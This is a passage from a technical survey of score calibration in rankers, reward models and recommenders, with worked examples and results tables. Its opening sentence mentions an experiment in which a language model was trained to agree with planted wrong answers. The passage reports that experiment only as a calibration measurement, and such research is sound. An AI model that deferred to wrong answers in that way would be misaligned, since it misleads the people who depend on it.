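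ECE estimates are also uncertain when all the data are pooled. Sahoo trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to agree with planted wrong answers and tested it on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Its ECE was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% interval for the original model's ECE ran from 0.075 to 0.126.

### Confidence in search results

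In *Not All Relevance Scores are Equal*, Cohen, Mitra and colleagues (2021) study uncertainty calibration in search. They run the last layers of the network 150 times for each query and document, switching off different units at random each time, to get a distribution of scores instead of a single score. The average estimates the document's relevance, and the spread estimates the model's uncertainty about it.

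One argument against using ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) for rankers is that their scores are not comparable across queries. Normalizing the scores with a softmax would not solve this, because each document's share depends on the length of the list. Two equally relevant documents get 0.5 each, while ten get 0.1 each, even if all are just as relevant as the first two.

Expected ranking calibration error uses pairs of one relevant and one non-relevant document for the same query. It groups pairs by the model's predicted probability that one document belongs above the other, then compares that probability with how often the document does belong above the other. For ordinary rankers with a single score per document, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding a constant to all of a query's scores therefore leaves the metric unchanged, so even a perfect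 result is not evidence of scale calibration.

The distributions reduced this error in five of six comparisons. For a small version of the language model BERT, the error fell from 0.703 to 0.465 on queries from a 2019 search evaluation. For an older type of network tested on a different document collection, it rose from 0.256 to 0.264. Cohen and colleagues describe the overall improvement as about 30%, but the six changes average about 18%. The remaining error is still large, given that a model that gave every pair a probability of 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5.

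Even so, the extra information helped a separate model decide where to cut off a list of results. With the small BERT model, it reached 80.6% of the best possible score, up from 77.3% with single scores.

### Confidence in reward models

Thies and colleagues measured uncertainty calibration in reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which most prompts come with four answers, one of them correct. They turned each model's four rewards into probabilities that each answer is the best, then compared these with the correct choices using ten bins of equal width. Their appendix gives the probability as an answer's reward divided by the sum of all four rewards. Bradley–Terry rewards can be negative, so this formula makes sense only if each reward is exponentiated first. Adding a constant to all four rewards then changes neither the probabilities nor the expected calibration error (ECE).

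Models with a low ECE also tended to be accurate. This link was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in the last two areas because a small mistake can ruin an answer, while quality in the first two varies by degree. ECE figures still need to be checked against accuracy. A model that gave each of the four answers a probability of 0.25 would have an ECE of exactly zero, because one answer in four is correct.

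ECE is misleading on comparison data if the test set always lists the preferred answer first. The outcome is then the same in every bin, and a model that correctly predicts 0.75 looks underconfident. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of estimating uncertainty in reward models, solves this by counting each pair in both orders. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* instead measures how often people agree with the answer the judge model favours. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses data in which the preferred item always comes second, and its reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability range.

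The models in *RewardUQ* output a reward and a margin of error for each answer. If rewards of 2.1 and 1.0 each have a margin of 0.3, the gap lies between 0.5 and 1.7, and the preference probability lies between 0.62 and 0.85. A separate calibration error penalises a lower bound above the observed frequency or an upper bound below it. Very wide margins would avoid this penalty, so *RewardUQ* also counts how often the model picks the right answer and the two reward intervals do not overlap. In its experiments, model size and the choice of starting model mattered most. None of this ties the rewards to an external scale, since rewards of 7.1 and 6.0 with the same margins would give the same probability bounds.

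### Confidence in offline reinforcement learning

An offline learner needs a way to detect unreliable value estimates. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) trains several networks to estimate the value of each state and uses their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. A disagreement of 0.5 may be large in one task and small in another, so UNIQ uses conformal prediction to convert it to a common unit. This technique measures a model's errors on held-out data and finds a threshold that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, do not exceed. If new data come from the same source, their errors should stay within the threshold about as often.

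UNIQ measures error as the difference between a state's estimated value and its training target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It divides the networks' disagreement by the threshold, then uses more cautious value estimates where the result is well above 1 and more optimistic ones where it is well below 1. Upadhyay notes that this applies a single rescaling to the whole dataset and does not provide a guarantee for each state.

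It also does little to make the values match the returns a policy will receive. Adding 5 to every value estimate would leave the disagreement unchanged and, with a discount factor of 0.99, would shift each error by only 0.05. On most tasks UNIQ deliberately moves its estimates away from those returns by subtracting a multiple of the disagreement from the values in its training targets.

UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine simulated movement tasks, compared with 81.6 for implicit Q-learning, the method it builds on. To test the conformal step, Upadhyay removed it in a single training run on each of four tasks. On one task, the score fell from 59.3 to 16.1. However, UNIQ's score for this task in the main results is 101.6, an average over three runs that include the one that scored 59.3. If the settings and scoring were the same, the other two runs must have averaged about 123, far above any other score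 reported for this task. A note in the main results suggests that UNIQ's scores may be the best from each run, which could explain the discrepancy but would also make the comparison with other methods less fair.

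## Calibrating a ranker after training or through its inputs

Post-hoc calibration puts a ranker on an external scale by leaving the ranker unchanged and learning a map from its scores to observed outcomes. The developer runs the finished ranker on labelled examples, fits a map to the pairs of score and label, and passes every new score through the map. The examples should preferably be new to the ranker. A ranker usually separates clicked from unclicked items better in its training data than elsewhere, so a map fitted to that data tends to produce overconfident predictions.

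### Three basic maps

Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, uses a logistic curve with two adjustable numbers:

p = σ(bs + c)

Here s is the ranker's score and p is the predicted click probability. Fitting b and c is ordinary logistic regression with the score as the only input, so the developer chooses the values that minimise the log loss. At the minimum, the predictions add up to the number of clicks in the fitting data, which makes the overall level right. The curve's shape is right only if the log-odds of a click rise linearly with the score. Kweon (2024), in *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications*, shows that they do when the scores of positive and negative examples each follow a normal distribution with the same variance.

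Binning divides the scores into intervals and predicts the average label in each, without assuming a particular shape for the relationship between score and label. Narrower intervals follow the data more closely, but each average then comes from fewer examples and is less reliable.

Isotonic regression considers every map that never decreases and picks the one with the smallest squared error. Suppose a ranker produces six different scores, and the results with each score have had 100 displays. From the lowest score to the highest, users clicked 2, 6, 7, 2, 10 and 12 times. The algorithm pools neighbours that are in the wrong order:

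1. The click rate drops from 7% to 2% between the third and fourth scores, so the algorithm replaces both rates with their average, 4.5%.
2. The second score's rate of 6% is now higher than the 4.5% that follows it. The algorithm pools all three scores, which gives (6 + 7 + 2) / 3 = 5%.
3. The rates are now 2%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 12%. They never fall, so the algorithm stops.

The table compares this result with Platt scaling and with binning into three pairs of neighbouring scores.

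| Score | Clicks in 100 displays | Platt scaling | Three bins | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 2% |
| 1.1 | 6 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 7 | 4.9% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 2.2 | 2 | 6.6% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 2.9 | 10 | 8.7% | 11.0% | 10% |
| 3.6 | 12 | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12% |

Each map predicts the observed total of 39 clicks. Only Platt scaling, with b ≈ 0.44 and c ≈ −3.62, keeps all six scores distinct. Binning can reverse the order. With a separate bin for each score, a score of 2.2 would get a prediction of 2%, while a score of 1.1 would get 6%. Isotonic regression cannot reverse the order, but it creates ties. A smoothed version removes many of these ties by interpolating linearly between points on the fitted curve.

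### Maps for uneven scores and missing data

Kweon, Kang and Yu (2022), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities with Personalized Ranking Models*, kept Platt scaling's smooth curve but added a third parameter. They had recommender systems in mind, where a user likes at most about a tenth of the catalogue. The scores of the many and varied unwanted items probably spread differently from those of the few wanted ones. If both groups follow normal distributions with different variances, σ₀² for unwanted items and σ₁² for wanted ones, the log-odds acquire a squared term:

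p = σ(as² + bs + c), where a = 1/(2σ₀²) − 1/(2σ₁²)

If the variances are equal, a = 0 and the formula reduces to Platt scaling. For skewed scores, Kweon and colleagues shift the scores to make them positive and use Gamma distributions instead, which gives p = σ(a ln s + bs + c).

The extra term can make the calibrated value fall as the score rises. With a = 0.1 and b = 1, for example, the Gaussian map decreases for scores below −5 and increases above that point. To preserve the ranking, the fit has to satisfy 2as + b > 0 for the Gaussian map, or a/s + b > 0 for the Gamma map, at both the lowest and the highest score. This preserves the order only within that range, so items that later score outside it can still change places.

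Some plausible score distributions cannot give an increasing map from score to probability of relevance. An older proposal uses an exponential distribution for irrelevant items and a normal one for relevant items. A normal distribution's upper tail shrinks faster than an exponential one's, so beyond some point the calculated probability of relevance falls as the score rises.

Kweon and colleagues also correct for missing data. A recommender's log shows which items a user interacted with, but an item without an interaction may be one the user never saw. They treat an interaction (Y = 1) as requiring two independent events: the user sees the item, with probability ω, and likes it. The corrected loss is

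−(Y/ω) ln p − (1 − Y/ω) ln(1 − p)

Suppose a quarter of users see an item and 40% of users would like it. Only 10% interact with it, but the average of Y/ω is 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40. On average, the corrected loss therefore equals the log loss the developer would compute if they knew everyone's preferences.

The weak point of the correction is its estimate of ω. Kweon and colleagues use the square root of the ratio between the item's interaction count and that of the most popular item, which assumes that few people saw an unpopular item. If many people saw it and disliked it, the estimate of ω is too low and the predicted preference is too high. The correction also changes the external scale from the probability of an interaction to the probability that the user likes the item. An ad auction doesn't need this correction because it uses the click rate among displayed ads, and its logs normally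 record the displays.

Kweon and colleagues report that both maps and the correction improved calibration with several recommenders. In a later comparison, Bai and colleagues found little advantage in the Gaussian map, but they used click predictors rather than recommenders trained with a pairwise loss.

### What one increasing map cannot repair

Applying a strictly increasing map to a ranker's scores does not change their order, so NDCG and AUC stay the same and ranking mistakes remain. Results with the same score can also have different click rates, either because users are on different devices or because ranking losses allow arbitrary shifts in scores between queries, and the map cannot separate these results.

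Bai and colleagues tested several single maps on two public click datasets. Avazu has about 40 million ad displays over ten days, and AliCCP has about 85 million examples from the shopping site Taobao. They trained a click model on the earliest three fifths of the data, fitted each map on the next fifth and tested it on the last fifth. The table also includes their method, Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration (UMC), which uses context. The field error is calculated relative to the click rate, with ads grouped by website.

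| Method | AUC, Avazu | ECE, Avazu | Field error, Avazu | AUC, AliCCP | ECE, AliCCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.7413 | 0.0413 | 0.4207 | 0.6348 | 0.0202 |
| Binning | 0.7309 | 0.0090 | 0.2701 | 0.5239 | 0.0076 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.7413 | 0.0088 | 0.2313 | 0.6348 | 0.0078 |
| Smoothed isotonic | 0.7413 | 0.0083 | 0.2147 | 0.6348 | 0.0080 |
| Platt scaling | 0.7413 | 0.0109 | 0.2294 | 0.6348 | 0.0078 |
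| Gaussian map | 0.7413 | 0.0095 | 0.2346 | 0.6348 | 0.0078 |
| UMC | 0.7521 | 0.0033 | 0.1172 | 0.6367 | 0.0058 |

All the single maps remove most of the ordinary calibration error on Avazu, with little difference between them. They reduce the field error by only about half, because each map corrects a given score the same way on every website. On AliCCP, binning has the lowest error of the single maps but almost destroys the ranking, probably because most predictions are low enough to fall into the same few bins.

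### Maps that use context

UMC gives each combination of features its own increasing map. Its inputs are the original prediction s and the example's features x, such as the website and the type of device. A neural network h outputs the slope of the map, and a final operation on that output keeps the slope positive. UMC then adds up the slope from zero to the log-odds of the original prediction:

U(s, x) = β + ∫ h(t, x) dt, from t = 0 to t = ln(s / (1 − s))

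A second network supplies a stretching factor and an offset for the same features, and the logistic function turns the result into a probability:

new prediction = σ(exp(w(x)) × U(s, x) + b(x))

Because the slope is positive, a higher original prediction always gives a higher new one when the features are the same. Two ads in one list usually have different features, so UMC can change their order. This is why its AUC differs from the original model's, and why UMC partly acts as a second ranking model.

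Bai and colleagues train UMC with the log loss plus a term they call the smooth calibration loss. They sort the new predictions into bins of equal width and compute

Σ (n_k / n) × (average label in bin k − average prediction in bin k)²

The extra loss is expected calibration error (ECE) with squared gaps instead of absolute ones. A single training batch leaves some bins with few examples, so the loss uses moving averages across batches. Ten bins worked best. Without the moving averages, the ECE on Avazu rose from 0.0033 to 0.0084, which was worse than the 0.0072 from training without the extra loss.

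In these tests, UMC without the features in its main network had an ECE of 0.0080, about the same as smoothed isotonic regression, so a more flexible curve alone contributed almost nothing to UMC's gains. Without the extra loss, UMC's ECE was 0.0072, worse than the 0.0042 and 0.0051 of two earlier network-based calibrators. The extra loss closely resembles ECE, so some improvement in ECE is unsurprising, but adding the loss also reduced the field error from 0.1672 to 0.1172.

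Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, tested UMC for a week in its video search, which has more than 400 million daily users. The system combines predictions of three kinds of behaviour (clicks and two measures of viewing) into one ranking score, so errors in their scale can change the order of the videos. One group of 5% of users got results based on UMC, and another got results based on smoothed isotonic regression. With UMC, watch time was 0.414% higher, effective video views were 0.411% higher and the click rate was 0.170% higher. Bai and colleagues regard changes above 0.1% as significant at this size but give no confidence intervals. The average response time rose from 30.43 to 30.45 milliseconds. UMC can also reorder videos itself, so better calibration may not account for the whole gain.

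*MLPlatt*, from the Polish shopping platform Allegro, avoids that ambiguity by using only features shared by all results in a list, such as the search phrase and the user's device. A small network condenses this context into a few numbers, and a second network combines them with the ranker's score to produce a click probability. The context can raise or lower the probabilities for a whole list, but it does not distinguish between the items in it.

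MLPlatt discourages order changes with a penalty but does not rule them out. The penalty is proportional to the slope wherever the predicted probability falls as the ranker's score rises. Without it, MLPlatt changed the order of 2.20% of 100,000 test listings, and with a penalty weight of 1 it changed 0.00%. A listing counted as changed only if the rank correlation between the old and new orders fell below 0.99, so two neighbours could swap places in a listing of eleven or more items without being counted. Still, NDCG was the same to four decimal places.

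The main test used 200 million search listings from Allegro and a ranker trained with a loss that leaves its scores uncalibrated. ConfCalib and DESC, also in the table, are recent calibrators for click predictions that also adjust for groups of users or items. The last three rows show regression-compatible ranking (RCR), which needs no calibration after training because it trains one model on both a click-probability loss and a ranking loss designed to be compatible with it. α is the weight on the ranking loss. The field error is the average of the ECEs for each of four devices.

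| Method | Field error | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.0277 | 0.2970 | 0.5671 |
| Smoothed isotonic | 0.0263 | 0.2965 | 0.5671 |
| ConfCalib | 0.0132 | 0.2943 | 0.6142 |
| DESC | 0.0025 | 0.2916 | 0.6225 |
| MLPlatt | 0.0021 | 0.2896 | 0.6350 |
| RCR, α = 0.001 | 0.0376 | 0.3060 | 0.6501 |
| RCR, α = 0.01 | 0.0394 | 0.3093 | 0.6477 |
| RCR, α = 0.1 | 0.0380 | 0.3124 | 0.6363 |

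MLPlatt and Platt scaling both have an NDCG of 0.5082, so they rank equally well within each list. MLPlatt's AUC is much higher because AUC also compares items across lists, and context helps put their scores on one scale. A simple form of context gives most of the gain in calibration. When the Allegro researchers reduced the second network to a single layer, which amounts to Platt scaling with a context-dependent intercept, the field error was 0.0061, compared with 0.0277 for ordinary Platt scaling.

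MLPlatt is far better calibrated than RCR, and its NDCG is slightly higher than the 0.5058 and 0.5061 of RCR with the two smaller weights. Its AUC is lower than that of all three RCR models, significantly so for two. RCR trains the whole ranker, including the parts that process item features, to predict clicks, which probably helps it separate clicked from unclicked items across lists.

It is puzzling that RCR has a higher field error in this test than a ranking model after plain Platt scaling, because with α = 0.001 RCR trains almost entirely on the click-probability loss. Its AUC is higher but its log loss is worse, which suggests that fitting a simple map afterwards could have improved its probabilities considerably. The Allegro researchers did not report such a test, so the comparison does not show that training first and calibrating later is better in general.

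On public data from AliExpress, context helped much less. The field error by country was 0.0028 for MLPlatt, 0.0032 for DESC and 0.0056 for Platt scaling, and their AUC values were within 0.0011 of each other. These data lacked the search phrase and provided only eight context features. Smoothed isotonic regression had a much higher error, 0.0709, which suggests a problem with how that baseline was set up. The researchers also kept only listings with at least one click, so the learned click probabilities would be too high for ordinary traffic, where many searches end without a click.

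### Probabilities for each position

Users click results near the top more often, partly because they are more likely to see them, and a single click probability per result doesn't show this effect. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* describes a calibration layer with one general output and one output for each of the first 25 positions, which estimates the probability of a click if the result appears there. For example, a job posting might have a click probability of 0.12 in first place and 0.05 in fifth. The layer resembles isotonic regression but also takes context features as inputs. During training, a click at position 5 affects only one of the 25 position outputs, the one for position 5.

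In job search, the position-specific outputs raised the AUC for clicks from 0.6704 to 0.7095. Part of this gain must come from the information about where a result appeared, rather than from better scoring of the job itself. Position-specific probabilities are still useful for auctions and other systems that decide where to place each result. The LinkedIn researchers also report that observed-to-expected ratios moved towards 1 after calibration, but give no figures.

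Their people search shows why such a layer can be necessary. Users rarely follow or message someone from the results, so the researchers train the predictions for each of these actions only on searches in which it occurred at least once. This keeps the predicted scores for rare actions from collapsing towards zero, and raised them about fivefold on average without a significant effect on ranking metrics. However, the scores can no longer serve directly as probabilities for all searches.

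### Giving the ranker explanations to read

*Explain then Rank* changes the ranker's input, whereas all of the methods above work with the scores a ranker already produces. It concerns rankers that process the text of queries and documents directly. These have far more parameters than rankers that use numerical features, but datasets with graded labels often cover fewer than a hundred queries. In this method, a large language model first writes explanations of how relevant a document is to a query. A smaller network, BERT, then scores the explanations without the query or the document as input.

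The researchers produce the explanations with Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter language model from 2023, in two ways:

- For literal explanations, the model judges whether a document is relevant and explains why. The method draws up to 20 responses and goes through them sentence by sentence. It keeps a sentence only if it differs enough from those already kept, up to a limit of 30. When the model is unsure, the combined text tends to be longer and to contain conflicting arguments.
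- For conditional explanations, the model argues once that the document is relevant and once that it is not. BERT encodes the two texts separately, and a final layer combines them into one score.

BERT then learns from human grades, using Yan and colleagues' softmax loss with a reference item. One test query is for an example of what a family advocate does, and the document describes the role in a custody case. Human judges graded the document 2 out of 3. An existing BERT ranker scored it 0.872, or 0.397 after Platt scaling. With the two kinds of explanation, the scores were 1.980 and 2.053.

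The experiments used two collections from shared evaluations of search systems. TREC has 97 training queries and 67 test queries, with documents graded from 0 to 3. NTCIR has 48 training queries and 16 test queries, with documents graded from 0 to 4. Most documents have low grades, so a model can get a low ECE by predicting low grades for everything. The researchers therefore introduced a balanced ECE, reported alongside the ordinary one, that computes the error separately for documents of each human grade and then averages the results.

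| Method | NDCG, TREC | ECE, TREC | Balanced ECE, TREC | NDCG, NTCIR | ECE, NTCIR | Balanced ECE, NTCIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing BERT ranker | 0.799 | 0.320 | 1.205 | 0.735 | 0.799 | 1.757 |
| Same ranker, Platt scaling | 0.799 | 0.125 | 1.141 | 0.735 | 0.457 | 1.624 |
| BERT trained on the original text | 0.738 | 0.266 | 1.253 | 0.727 | 0.546 | 1.756 |
| Llama 2 assigns the grade | 0.786 | 1.246 | 1.000 | 0.728 | 1.194 | 1.294 |
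| Literal explanations | 0.815 | 0.067 | 0.996 | 0.742 | 0.355 | 1.534 |
| Conditional explanations | 0.822 | 0.428 | 0.862 | 0.720 | 0.257 | 1.405 |

The version of *Explain then Rank* in the 2025 Findings of the ACL, a language-processing conference, claims that its method improves scale calibration by up to 25%. This matches the fall in balanced ECE on TREC from 1.141 with Platt scaling to 0.862 with conditional explanations. On the same data, conditional explanations raised the ordinary ECE from 0.125 to 0.428, which is worse than no calibration. On NTCIR, giving Llama 2 the grading instructions and asking for a grade produced the lowest balanced ECE, but this method had the highest ordinary ECE on both collections.

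Balanced ECE has a serious flaw of its own as a measure of calibration, because it rewards a model for spreading its predictions across the scale even when the evidence does not justify it. Suppose half of the documents with a certain description have grade 0 and the other half have grade 3, and nothing in the text distinguishes them. A prediction of 1.5 for all of them is scale-calibrated, but it is 1.5 away from the true grade in both groups, so the balanced ECE is 1.5.

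The evidence is stronger for literal explanations, which beat Platt scaling on every metric in the table for both collections. The comparison with BERT trained on the original text is especially direct, because both models had the same starting weights, labels and loss. Explanations also helped with three other training losses. The benefit doesn't come only from Llama 2's verdict, since averaging 20 of its yes-or-no judgements and applying Platt scaling gave an ECE of 0.145 on TREC, compared with 0.067 for literal explanations. The NTCIR results are much less certain because they come from only 16 test queries.

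The method requires a lot of computation. TREC has about 283 candidate documents per query, so a search could require thousands of explanations before BERT scores anything. The 2024 version of the paper says the method is too slow for live search and suggests training a smaller model to imitate it. The 2025 version argues that the method needs a comparable amount of computation to other rankers built on language models, because it takes several likely explanations from one call instead of calling the model repeatedly. Writing long explanations is still much slower than LinkedIn's approach, in which a small language model reads each candidate and outputs its scores without generating any text.

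## Calibrating during training with regression terms, a second output or a reference item

Fitting a calibration map after training doesn't stop the ranker's scores from drifting, so a developer who keeps training on new clicks has to keep refitting the map. The alternative is to change the training loss so that it ties the scores to an external scale. The oldest way to do this is to add a regression loss to a ranking loss, which Sculley proposed in 2010 as combined regression and ranking.

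### Combined regression and ranking

Sculley's method trains one model on a weighted sum of a pointwise loss and a pairwise loss. According to Menon and colleagues' summary of the results, its AUC was generally no worse than that of a model trained only to rank, and its predicted amounts sometimes improved as well.

That improvement is surprising, because a pairwise loss does not depend on the level of the scores. Research on click prediction offers an explanation for cases where clicks are rare. *Understanding the Ranking Loss for Recommendation with Sparse User Feedback* (2024) found that adding a ranking loss lowered the log loss on new data. Hallman (2026), in *Improving Pointwise Predictions with a Pairwise Ranker*, summarises the explanation as the ranking loss keeping the gradients on unclicked items from vanishing. With the log loss alone, the gradient for an unclicked item equals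 its predicted click probability, so a prediction of 0.01 gives a gradient of only 0.01. If a pairwise logistic loss also compares this item with a clicked one whose prediction is 0.02, the comparison adds a gradient of 0.33, and the model learns much more from the unclicked item.

In 2012, Menon and colleagues compared Sculley's method with their own, which trains a linear ranker and then applies isotonic regression. On hospital data, the two had almost the same squared error, 0.0461 and 0.0460. On data from a charity's mail campaign, Sculley's method would have earned $13,250, plain logistic regression $13,338, and their own method $13,671. The largest difference was on a dataset with many unlabelled positives, where the squared error was 0.0557 for Sculley's method and 0.0419 for theirs.

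Most of that last gain came from the isotonic map. Logistic regression followed by isotonic regression reached 0.0423 without any ranking loss, and Menon and colleagues did not try the map on Sculley's model. The result still supports learning the order first and the scale second, an approach that *CAIRO* (Zhao, Shi and Yang, 2026) extends to regression in general.

### A weighted sum of losses

Yan and colleagues adapted Sculley's idea to deep networks and listwise losses. The total loss is

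α × ranking loss + (1 − α) × regression loss, with α between 0 and 1

Both losses apply to the same scores. The ranking loss is translation-invariant, so only the regression loss determines the overall level of the scores. If the regression loss is the log loss and α is below 1, the predicted click probabilities at the minimum of the combined loss add up to the list's expected number of clicks.

The individual probabilities can still be wrong. For the two results with click probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, weighting the softmax loss and the log loss equally gives predictions of about 0.56 and 0.34. These add up to the correct total of 0.9 but are too close together, because the softmax loss is lowest at a score difference of 0.693, while the log loss is lowest at the correct difference of 1.253. The next section describes ways to remove this conflict.

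### A shared network with two outputs

Yan and colleagues' second method keeps the two losses apart by giving the network two output layers. Both read the same hidden layers, but each has its own weights and produces its own score:

α × ranking loss on the ranking output + (1 − α) × regression loss on the main output

After training, the system drops the ranking output and uses only the main output to rank results and predict amounts. The ranking loss changes the shared layers but not the main output's own weights. The shared layers may then provide features that also help the main output order results correctly.

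This protects calibration because the main output is trained only on the regression loss. The benefit to ranking is indirect, so the network could learn an excellent order in its ranking output while the main output, which users see, improves only a little.

### A reference item with a fixed score

The third method changes the ranking loss itself. Yan and colleagues add a virtual candidate to every list, with a score fixed at 0 and a label y₀ that the developer chooses. With a softmax loss, this gives what they call the calibrated softmax loss:

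−Σᵢ yᵢsᵢ + (y₀ + Σᵢ yᵢ) ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

The sums cover the real items, and the 1 inside the logarithm is exp(0), the reference item's contribution. The slope with respect to sᵢ is

(y₀ + Σⱼ yⱼ) × exp(sᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)) − yᵢ

If the same list appears many times, the average labels take the place of the individual ones, and the expected loss is lowest where these slopes are zero. The best scores follow in three steps:

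1. Each real item's softmax share equals its share of all the labels, including y₀: exp(sᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)) = yᵢ / (y₀ + Σⱼ yⱼ).
2. All the shares add up to one, so the reference item's share is 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)) = y₀ / (y₀ + Σⱼ yⱼ).
3. Dividing the first equation by the second gives exp(sᵢ) = yᵢ / y₀, or y₀ exp(sᵢ) = yᵢ.

The function f(s) = y₀ exp(s) therefore converts a score to its expected label. It increases with s, and it is the same for every query because every list has the same reference item. This is the second half of Yan and colleagues' Proposition 7, which states that calibrated softmax is a scale-calibrated loss.

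If y₀ = 0.1 in the example with click probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the labels add up to 1, so the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Item | Expected label | Best score | 0.1 × exp(score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better result | 0.6 | ln 6 ≈ 1.792 | 0.6 |
| Other result | 0.3 | ln 3 ≈ 1.099 | 0.3 |
| Reference item | 0.1 | 0 (fixed) | 0.1 |

The two real scores still differ by 0.693, as with the plain softmax loss. But a list with click probabilities of 0.06 and 0.03, which is equivalent to this one under plain softmax, now gets scores of −0.511 and −1.204. Multiplying their exponentials by 0.1 recovers the click probabilities.

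Any uniform shift away from the best scores raises the loss (Proposition 7, first half). In the example, the lowest expected loss is 0.898. Adding 1 to both real scores raises it to 0.933, because the reference item's share falls from 0.1 to 0.039. Subtracting 1 raises it to 0.957, because the reference item's share grows to 0.232. Yan and colleagues' proof covers only small shifts, but the loss is strictly convex in the size of the shift, so the result holds for large ones too.

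The strength of this hold on the level depends on y₀. If Y is the sum of the expected labels, a small shift w raises the loss by about

½ × [y₀Y / (y₀ + Y)] × w²

The factor in brackets is always smaller than y₀. In the example, it is 0.09 for y₀ = 0.1 and about 0.01 for y₀ = 0.01. The corresponding factor for the log loss is 0.45. A small y₀ therefore prevents endless drift in principle, but it only weakly corrects errors in the level.

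The exponential conversion also has no upper limit. With y₀ = 0.1, a score of 2.5 converts to a click probability of 1.22. A probability above 1 cannot occur at the ideal minimum, but a network with imperfect scores could produce one.

Adding a reference item to RankNet makes the loss also compare each real item with a score of 0. Items with labels above y₀ contribute −ln σ(sᵢ), and items with labels below y₀ contribute −ln σ(−sᵢ). For clicks and a y₀ just above zero, these extra terms are exactly the log loss, so calibrated RankNet is the sum of RankNet and the log loss with equal weights. In the two-result example, scores of 0.405 and −0.847 minimise both parts, so the sum recovers the correct click probabilities.

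### Results on public search data

Yan and colleagues compared the three methods on Web30K and Istella in 2022. All models used the same network, with hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 256 units, and differed only in their loss and in settings tuned on separate validation queries. One set of experiments used the full relevance grades from 0 to 4, and the other counted every grade above 0 as a 1. About 51% of Web30K's documents have grade 0, compared with 96% of Istella's.

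The baselines were a pointwise loss, a plain softmax loss, and the same softmax model with Platt scaling (Softmax-Platt). The new methods also used softmax as their ranking loss. The first table gives results for yes-or-no labels, with expected calibration error (ECE) computed per query.

| Method | NDCG@10, Web30K | NDCG@10, Istella | Log loss, Web30K | Log loss, Istella | ECE, Web30K | ECE, Istella |
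|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.4566 | 0.6379 | 0.5864 | 0.0600 | 0.1136 | 0.0175 |
| Softmax | 0.5002 | 0.6978 | 2.6648 | 2.5206 | 0.5432 | 0.5962 |
| Softmax-Platt | 0.5002 | 0.6978 | 0.6175 | 0.0651 | 0.1491 | 0.0241 |
| Weighted sum | 0.4971 | 0.6857 | 0.6013 | 0.0618 | 0.1264 | 0.0207 |
| Two outputs | 0.4952 | 0.6615 | 0.6019 | 0.0638 | 0.1272 | 0.0228 |
| Calibrated softmax | 0.5014 | 0.6980 | 0.6265 | 0.0645 | 0.1601 | 0.0229 |

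The second table covers the full grades, so its ECE is in grade points.

| Method | NDCG@10, Web30K | NDCG@10, Istella | Squared error, Web30K | Squared error, Istella | ECE, Web30K | ECE, Istella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.4956 | 0.6786 | 0.5456 | 0.1243 | 0.1883 | 0.0541 |
| Softmax | 0.5002 | 0.6978 | 67,300 | 16,800,000 | 123.3 | 955.4 |
| Softmax-Platt | 0.5002 | 0.6978 | 0.5534 | 0.1368 | 0.2084 | 0.0621 |
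| Weighted sum | 0.4977 | 0.6838 | 0.5706 | 0.2782 | 0.1996 | 0.1971 |
| Two outputs | 0.5005 | 0.6914 | 0.5411 | 0.1490 | 0.1838 | 0.1033 |
| Calibrated softmax | 0.5010 | 0.6990 | 0.5587 | 0.1351 | 0.2253 | 0.0607 |

Yan and colleagues tested stability by fitting a straight line to the average score over the last part of training, for example the last 100 evaluations. They called training unstable if the line rose or fell by more than the scores' average distance from it. By this test, the softmax model was unstable on both datasets with both kinds of labels, with or without Platt scaling, while the pointwise models and all three new methods were stable in every case.

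Calibrated softmax has the highest NDCG@10 in all four comparisons, although its lead over plain softmax is never more than 0.0012. Its ECE is higher than the pointwise model's in all four. These calibration results are less favourable than the written summary by Yan and colleagues. They describe the new losses in their abstract as nearly optimal for both ranking and calibration, and write in the main text that calibrated softmax tends to be as well calibrated as the pointwise baselines.

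The gap is clearest on Web30K with yes-or-no labels, where the ECE is 0.160 for calibrated softmax, 0.149 for Softmax-Platt and 0.114 for the pointwise model. Calibrated softmax is significantly worse than Softmax-Platt both here and with Web30K's full grades. Since much of the pointwise model's 0.114 could be noise, the true calibration errors may differ by a larger ratio than these ECEs do.

Calibrated softmax also has a worse log loss than the pointwise model on Web30K. About 49% of the dataset's documents have a grade above 0, so predicting that share for every document would give a log loss of about 0.693. The pointwise model lowers this by 0.107 and calibrated softmax by only 0.067. Calibrated softmax may do worse because a small y₀ constrains the scale of the scores only weakly, and Yan and colleagues' tuning plots for Web30K cover y₀ values from about 0.005 to 0.02. On Istella, calibrated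 softmax does much better and beats Softmax-Platt by a small but significant margin on both calibration metrics.

Bai and colleagues later credited calibrated softmax with stopping training from diverging and with producing calibrated outputs. The experiments support the first claim more firmly than the second.

The weighted sum failed on Istella's full grades, where its squared error of 0.278 was higher than the about 0.245 a model would get by predicting the average grade for every document. This is probably because the same score is trained on two very different losses. For documents that are almost certainly irrelevant, squared error is lowest at scores near 0, but the softmax loss keeps falling as their scores drop further below those of the relevant documents.

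### The trade-off between ranking and calibration

The tables show one setting for each method. Yan and colleagues also varied α for the first two methods and y₀ for the third, then plotted NDCG@10 against log loss or squared error.

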